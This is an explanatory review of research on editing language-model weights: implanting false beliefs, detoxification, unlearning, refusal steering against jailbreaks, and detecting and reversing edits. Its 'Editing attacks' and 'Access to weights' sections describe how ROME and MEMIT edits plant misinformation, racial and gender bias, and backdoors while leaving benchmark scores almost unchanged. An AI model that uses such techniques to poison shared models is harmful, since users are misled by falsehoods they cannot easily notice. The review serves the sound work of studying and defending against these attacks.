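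The third criterion uses truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states to separate true statements from false ones. An implanted fact passes if the probe labels the false claim true and the original claim false.

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive instructions and kept the most effective. For AlphaEdit, they broke each description into single-sentence claims and rewrote every claim as a subject with an old and a new object. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

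Prompting worked well on the generality tests but failed under pressure. Synthetic document finetuning did well on all three criteria, except with the most implausible facts. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, extra reasoning made little difference. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. But the implanted beliefs could be inconsistent. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test, probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods detected all but the most plausible ones.

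AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact but did not produce a coherent set of beliefs. Making many differently worded edits for each claim did not consistently improve the results.

Slocum and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between context and brevity. The claim "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short, but the model can't connect it to the 2022 Kansas abortion vote it is meant to describe. Adding the context makes the edit attach the new answer to the whole opening and not just to the subject, because the internal state at the subject's last word carries information about everything before it. This complements the negation results, since words before the position that carries the edit can affect the key too much and words after it can't affect the key at all.

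### Was the comparison fair?

AlphaEdit was designed for short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, but this comparison used it to implant whole narratives. The cake fact alone also included frozen butter, olive oil, vinegar and a quarter of a cup of vanilla. Synthetic document finetuning also used far more text, about 20 million words and word fragments of generated text per fact, at a cost of roughly $80.

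The set-up also differed from the original AlphaEdit in other ways. Slocum and colleagues describe editing a single layer instead of several, and they estimated the null space from 20,000 Wikipedia samples instead of 100,000. They also describe changing the up-projection matrix, the first in a feed-forward layer, whereas the original method changes the last. If that description is accurate, the experiment tested a variant of the method. Readers could reasonably discount the size of AlphaEdit's deficit for these reasons.

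But the generality tests measure what a safety application would need, and even a short edit should affect the code a model writes for an oven. Two further experiments on synthetic document finetuning also suggest that the length of the narratives doesn't fully explain AlphaEdit's problem.

In the first, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and varied their diversity. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on diverse documents, but they were much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. AlphaEdit's training signal is even narrower, because it optimises the new value to produce one answer to one prompt. Rewording the prompt doesn't show the model how the fact would be used, which may be why extra rewrites did not help.

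The second experiment restricted finetuning to rank-1 updates, the smallest kind of change to a weight matrix. With ten passes through the documents instead of one, the model still acquired strong beliefs. A small weight change can therefore be enough to implant a belief, but AlphaEdit seems to lack a way to find the right change.

In its basic form, synthetic document finetuning made models bring up the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions. Mixing in web pages reduced this. Starting every synthetic document with a special tag also helped, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly when the tag was present. Synthetic document finetuning also has no equivalent of AlphaEdit's guarantee for preserved knowledge.

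### AnyEdit and longer texts

He's group addressed the length problem in *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which gives two reasons why changing the internal state at a single position can't reliably produce a long answer. The unedited model assigns a very low probability to a long proof or piece of code, so the change would have to be very large. The influence of a single position also fades with distance, so the change barely affects the later parts of an answer of more than 100 tokens (words or word fragments).

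AnyEdit therefore edits one position for each chunk of the text:

1. Divide the wanted answer Y into chunks Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₖ, either of a fixed length or at sentence boundaries.
2. Give the model the question X and adjust its internal state at the last position before Y₁ until Y₁ becomes the likely continuation.
3. Give it X and Y₁, and adjust the state at the end of Y₁ until Y₂ becomes likely. Repeat to the end of the text.
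4. Change the weights by least squares, as MEMIT does, so that the model produces all of these adjusted states itself.

The justification is the chain rule for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Leaving out the edited states, the rule is

I(X; Y) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(X; Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁).

One long problem thus becomes a sum of short ones, each with its own position to edit. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method can update any knowledge in a language model, but the rule shows only that the goal can be divided. Step 4 still has to fit every chunk into the same weights, where they can interfere with one another.

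On Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AnyEdit beat strong baselines by 21.5% on average. The tests included a new dataset, EditEverything, whose entries cover mathematics, news, code and biochemistry and run up to 458 tokens. The model answers the original question, a paraphrase, or a sub-question about part of the content, and the scores measure how closely its output resembles the intended text in wording and meaning.

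Tian, He and colleagues (2026) address this interference between chunks in *AnyEdit++*, which comes from a different group. They prove that the similarity of two chunks' keys limits the error one chunk causes in the other. They argue that fixed-length chunks make neighbouring keys too similar, for instance by cutting a function definition in half. Their version starts a new chunk where the next word is hardest for the model to predict. This reduced the average similarity in meaning between chunks from 0.594 to 0.509, and they report better editing results on mathematics, code and narrative. Their criticism does not apply to the original AnyEdit's other method, which divides a text by sentence.

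Neither the negation study nor the belief-depth study included AnyEdit. AnyEdit's sub-questions come closest to testing use, but they are still about the content of the edited passage. There is some reason to doubt that AnyEdit would do much better than AlphaEdit on the cake tests. Every key after the first comes from within the new passage, so those parts of the edit are designed to take effect when the model is already writing that passage, and nothing would prompt a model to begin reciting it while estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

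## Removing harmful content and planting it

A factual edit changes one short answer about one subject and one relation. Detoxification, which means changing a model so that it stops producing harmful or abusive text, is much broader because the model should respond with a full refusal to every request of the same harmful kind, however it is worded. ROME and MEMIT locate where a model stores a fact about a subject, but a request for help with hacking a cash machine involves no such fact.

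### Detoxification

In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that can handle whole responses. DINM compares a model's internal states on safe and unsafe inputs to find the region to change. FT-M fine-tunes the model on attacks paired with safe responses. The researchers did not test AlphaEdit. The study covered six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each test item combined a harmful question with wording meant to get around the model's refusals.

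Earlier studies usually had a classifier label each response safe or unsafe. Dong and colleagues noticed that many "safe" responses were gibberish, such as the word "Car" repeated, which they call pseudo-detoxification. On 50 test items, a strong DINM edit removed nearly all unsafe responses, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost only repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses.

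For the remaining tests they counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures, and tuned the settings for each model accordingly. They then edited each model on ten harmful requests, one at a time, and checked all ten after every edit. Failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became repetitive, while on Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe responses increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits, although the first few had also made it safer on requests not yet edited.

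When the edit and the test were in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently across nine languages. Other models did especially badly in Bengali and Hindi. Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages, with Qwen2-7B the main exception.

The samples were small, and the ten edits came in a single random order, so the ranking of models may not be reliable. The general problem is probably real, because the repetition detector flagged only extreme cases and would have missed milder damage.

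### Unlearning

Unlearning has a stricter aim than detoxification. It should remove the chosen knowledge from the model so that nobody can recover it by rephrasing the question or attacking the model. An edit can make a model output "I don't know", but the model may still contain the answer.

In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit and other editing methods to replace answers with refusals, and compared them with methods designed for unlearning. They used one dataset of real-world facts that the models had learned in their original training, and another of details from invented contracts, which the researchers had first taught the models by fine-tuning.

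The table shows how much Llama2-7B's answers overlapped with the correct ones after unlearning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before unlearning, the overlap was 0.82 for the real-world facts and 1.00 for the contracts. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the material to forget while limiting it on the material to keep. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know". WISE, an editing method, stores changes in an added memory.

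| Method | Real facts to forget | Real facts to keep | Contracts to forget | Contracts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

AlphaEdit had the best balance of the four on real-world facts. It was also the most robust when GPT-4 rephrased the questions. Its overlap rose only to 0.14, compared with 0.42 for gradient difference and 0.52 for DPO.

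On the contracts, AlphaEdit destroyed most of what it should have kept. The result on Mistral-7B was even worse, with an overlap of 0.12 on the contracts to keep. Zexi Li and colleagues describe AlphaEdit as performing well in all settings, but their own figures do not support this. They suggest that models may hold fine-tuned knowledge differently from knowledge learned in the original training. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit normally draws its sample of knowledge to preserve from Wikipedia, which contains nothing about these invented contracts, so the projection would have done little to protect them.

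Low overlap also doesn't show that the model refused properly. In one example, the model edited with AlphaEdit no longer gave the right answer but produced stray words such as "times". Having the model write a refusal tailored to each question before editing helped, and 20 human raters found AlphaEdit's answers more trustworthy afterwards.

These scores don't measure what remains inside the model. Xie and colleagues found that edited models still tend to give the old answer, partly because certain attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) in the later layers still encode the original knowledge. They found a pattern consistent with this in models that had supposedly unlearned something. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward matrices in earlier layers and leaves those heads unchanged, so some of the old knowledge probably survives.

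### Steering a model towards refusal

The null-space constraint has worked better when used to make models refuse harmful requests without changing their weights, as in *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Xiangnan He is not an author, but his AlphaEdit co-authors Junfeng Fang, Xiang Wang and Tat-Seng Chua are.

AlphaSteer builds on activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while it processes a prompt. Researchers can find a refusal vector r by subtracting the average state on prompts that the model obeys from the average state on prompts that it refuses. Adding r to every prompt makes the model refuse harmless requests as well. AlphaSteer therefore makes the added vector depend on the state h:

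h′ = h + λΔPh.

Here λ sets the strength. P is a projection like AlphaEdit's, but Sheng and colleagues compute it from the model's states on harmless prompts. Ph is therefore close to zero for similar prompts, and the state barely changes. They then choose Δ by least squares so that ΔPh is close to r for a sample of harmful prompts.

They tested three models with seven kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The general score averages the results of four tests covering instruction following, mathematics and the harmless questions from XSTest.

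| Model | Version | Attacks resisted (%) | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 48.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | r on every prompt | 100.0 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 20.6 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | r on every prompt | 100.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | original | 24.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | r on every prompt | 99.4 | 2.4 |
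| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 62.4 |

These results are much better than those of any detoxification edit, probably because many harmful prompts can share one refusal direction, whereas factual edits need a new value for each fact. The weakest result was on Llama, which resisted only 63% of attacks written in cipher.

The guarantee has the same limits as AlphaEdit's. It covers only the harmless prompts that were sampled, and it is approximate because Sheng and colleagues also treat small eigenvalues as zero. They did not test larger models or reasoning models. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which introduces a competing method, reports that its method gave better combinations of safety and general ability than AlphaSteer on three models. The gap was largest on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found little damage from AlphaSteer.

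Steering also leaves harmful knowledge in the weights, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the steering step. MLLMEraser, a 2025 method He co-authored, presumably has the same limitation, since it uses activation steering for unlearning in models that handle images and text.

### Side effects on safety

Edits unrelated to safety might still weaken it. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made long runs of ordinary factual edits and reported that even a few dozen could compromise a model's safety. They tested seven methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and measured safety on Llama2-7B with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, a test of whether it can recognise toxic statements.

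Neither benchmark measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Some scores improved after 100 edits, which Qi Li and colleagues attribute to severe disruption of the model's knowledge. If a damaged model can score higher, the benchmarks are a poor guide to safety after that many edits. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

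The study predates AlphaEdit, and its limit of a few dozen edits no longer applies to the best methods. LLaMA3 maintained its general abilities and XSTest score through thousands of AlphaEdit edits, although it eventually broke down.

### Editing attacks

Planting a falsehood is easier than removing one, because a developer who wants to remove it has to block every route to the old answer. A shallow edit can be enough for an attacker, who may need only one question to produce the wrong answer.

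Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, called this threat an "editing attack". They tested ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and in-context editing, which puts the new claim in the prompt without changing the weights. After editing with ROME, Llama3-8B repeated 90% of commonsense falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, compared with 1% before. It repeated 52% of obscure technical falsehoods. Results varied between models, and ROME planted only 45% of the commonsense falsehoods in Alpaca-7B.

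They also planted stereotypes. After ROME edits, the share of questions on which Llama3-8B gave the intended racially biased answer rose from 14.8% to 100%. Planting a single biased sentence about gender also increased biased answers to unrelated questions, including some about race and religion. The second result is more worrying because checking only the edited sentence would not reveal the extent of the damage.

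General test scores hardly changed. After one ROME edit that planted misinformation, Llama3-8B's score fell from 62.40 to 61.12 on BoolQ and from 99.60 to 99.56 on the maths benchmark GSM8K. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary users would struggle to notice an attack. But their GSM8K scores are suspiciously high. Sheng and colleagues measured 81 for the newer Llama-3.1-8B, so Chen and colleagues' scoring may have been too lenient to detect modest damage.

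*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence, using a benchmark of almost 6,000 test cases of misinformation, 127 of bias and 800 of unsafe behaviour. Many of the questions require several steps of reasoning. The table shows results for misinformation on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same.

| Method | Planted answer given | Portability | Locality | Multi-step questions, before → after |
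|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 41.7 | 15.6 → 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 72.1 | 38.7 | 36.8 | 15.0 → 16.1 |
| WISE | 100 | 98.6 | 100 | 13.3 → 47.9 |

With ROME and MEMIT, the falsehood rarely spread into longer reasoning, which agrees with the evidence that weight edits are shallow and limits the harm such an attack can do. WISE spread it much further. Mao and colleagues also report that stronger models are more vulnerable, with planted facts reaching the final answer in about 70% of multi-step questions on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. Those edits worked through the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so they show how readily a capable model uses false information it is given.

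Mao and colleagues say that malicious edits are hard to detect because they largely preserve general abilities. In their table, ROME and MEMIT barely changed general test scores, but they changed more than half of the unrelated answers, which a user could notice by checking a few neighbouring facts. For bias edits, all the reported scores and error margins are identical to those that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent confirmation.

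Neither study tested AlphaEdit. Its better specificity would plausibly help attackers as well as developers, because an edit that disturbs fewer neighbouring facts is harder to notice. Editing can also plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. He, Fang and Jiang co-authored a 2026 ICLR paper on such attacks.

### Access to weights

Paul Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the broader case in *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, presented at ICML. Free software libraries let people with little programming skill edit a model. MEMIT takes less than three minutes to change ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The edited model runs as fast as before and mostly behaves the same.

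Their most practical concern is how people share models. Anyone can download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face, alter it, and upload it again with a description that nobody verifies. Someone could upload a model that really does summarise news articles better but also contains a few planted political claims. Readers who noticed an error would probably assume it was an ordinary AI mistake.

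An attacker needs access to the weights, which limits the threat because most people use products such as ChatGPT, whose developers control the weights. But Youssef and colleagues argue that journalists and organizations with confidential data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that an employee could tamper with a closed model. People who download altered models from unknown sources are the most exposed.

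Another reply is that an attacker could fine-tune the model instead. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing needs less data and has fewer side effects, but results from Chen and colleagues weaken that argument. On Llama3-8B, fine-tuning one layer planted commonsense falsehoods about as often as ROME did (88% versus 90%) and obscure ones more often (67% versus 52%). Synthetic document finetuning implants claims more deeply still, though it requires more resources. Restricting editing methods would therefore do little to protect users. Checking where a model came from and how it was modified, which Youssef and colleagues also recommend, would help against both kinds of attack.

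### Detecting and reversing edits

A user who has the original weights can compare them with the suspect copy and see every change. Detection is harder when the original is missing, or when legitimate fine-tuning has also changed many weights.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a way to identify a planted answer from the edited matrix alone. They made 600 known edits to a model, each in a separate copy, and trained other weights in the model to name the new answer from the edited matrix. For ROME edits, this identified the answer 99% of the time on GPT2-XL, 96% on Llama 3 and 91% on Qwen2.5. Accuracy was somewhat lower for types of fact that had not appeared in training, at 91% on Llama 3 and 87% on Qwen2.5.

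However, an investigator may not know which method an attacker used. Mao and colleagues trained a different kind of detector, which uses a model's outputs and internal states. It identified ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but they report that such detectors generalize poorly to editing methods absent from the training data.

Youssef and colleagues reverse an edit using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size. An edit has to push strongly towards one answer, so it tends to show up in the largest components, which they delete. With the best settings, this restored the model's original next word in about 94% of cases on GPT2-XL, 80% on GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% on Qwen2.5. The planted answer still appeared in about a quarter of the Qwen2.5 cases. Each model tested had only a single ROME edit, the simplest case.

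Deleting whole components also removes edits that the owner wanted. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to avoid this by shrinking only the entries within each component that matter most for the facts they want to reverse. They tested four editing methods, including AlphaEdit. On GPT2-XL edited with ROME, deleting whole components left 21% of the other edits' outputs unchanged, compared with 74% for the selective method and 85% for a baseline that re-edited the chosen facts. The selective method also needs a list of the facts to reverse, so those edits must be detected first, and it succeeds only on models with a moderate number of edits.

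Successful reversal helps a user whose model has been tampered with, but it is a problem for a developer who relies on editing for unlearning. If deleting a few components brings back the original answer, the edit had only hidden it, and someone with access to the weights might recover a dangerous fact in the same way.
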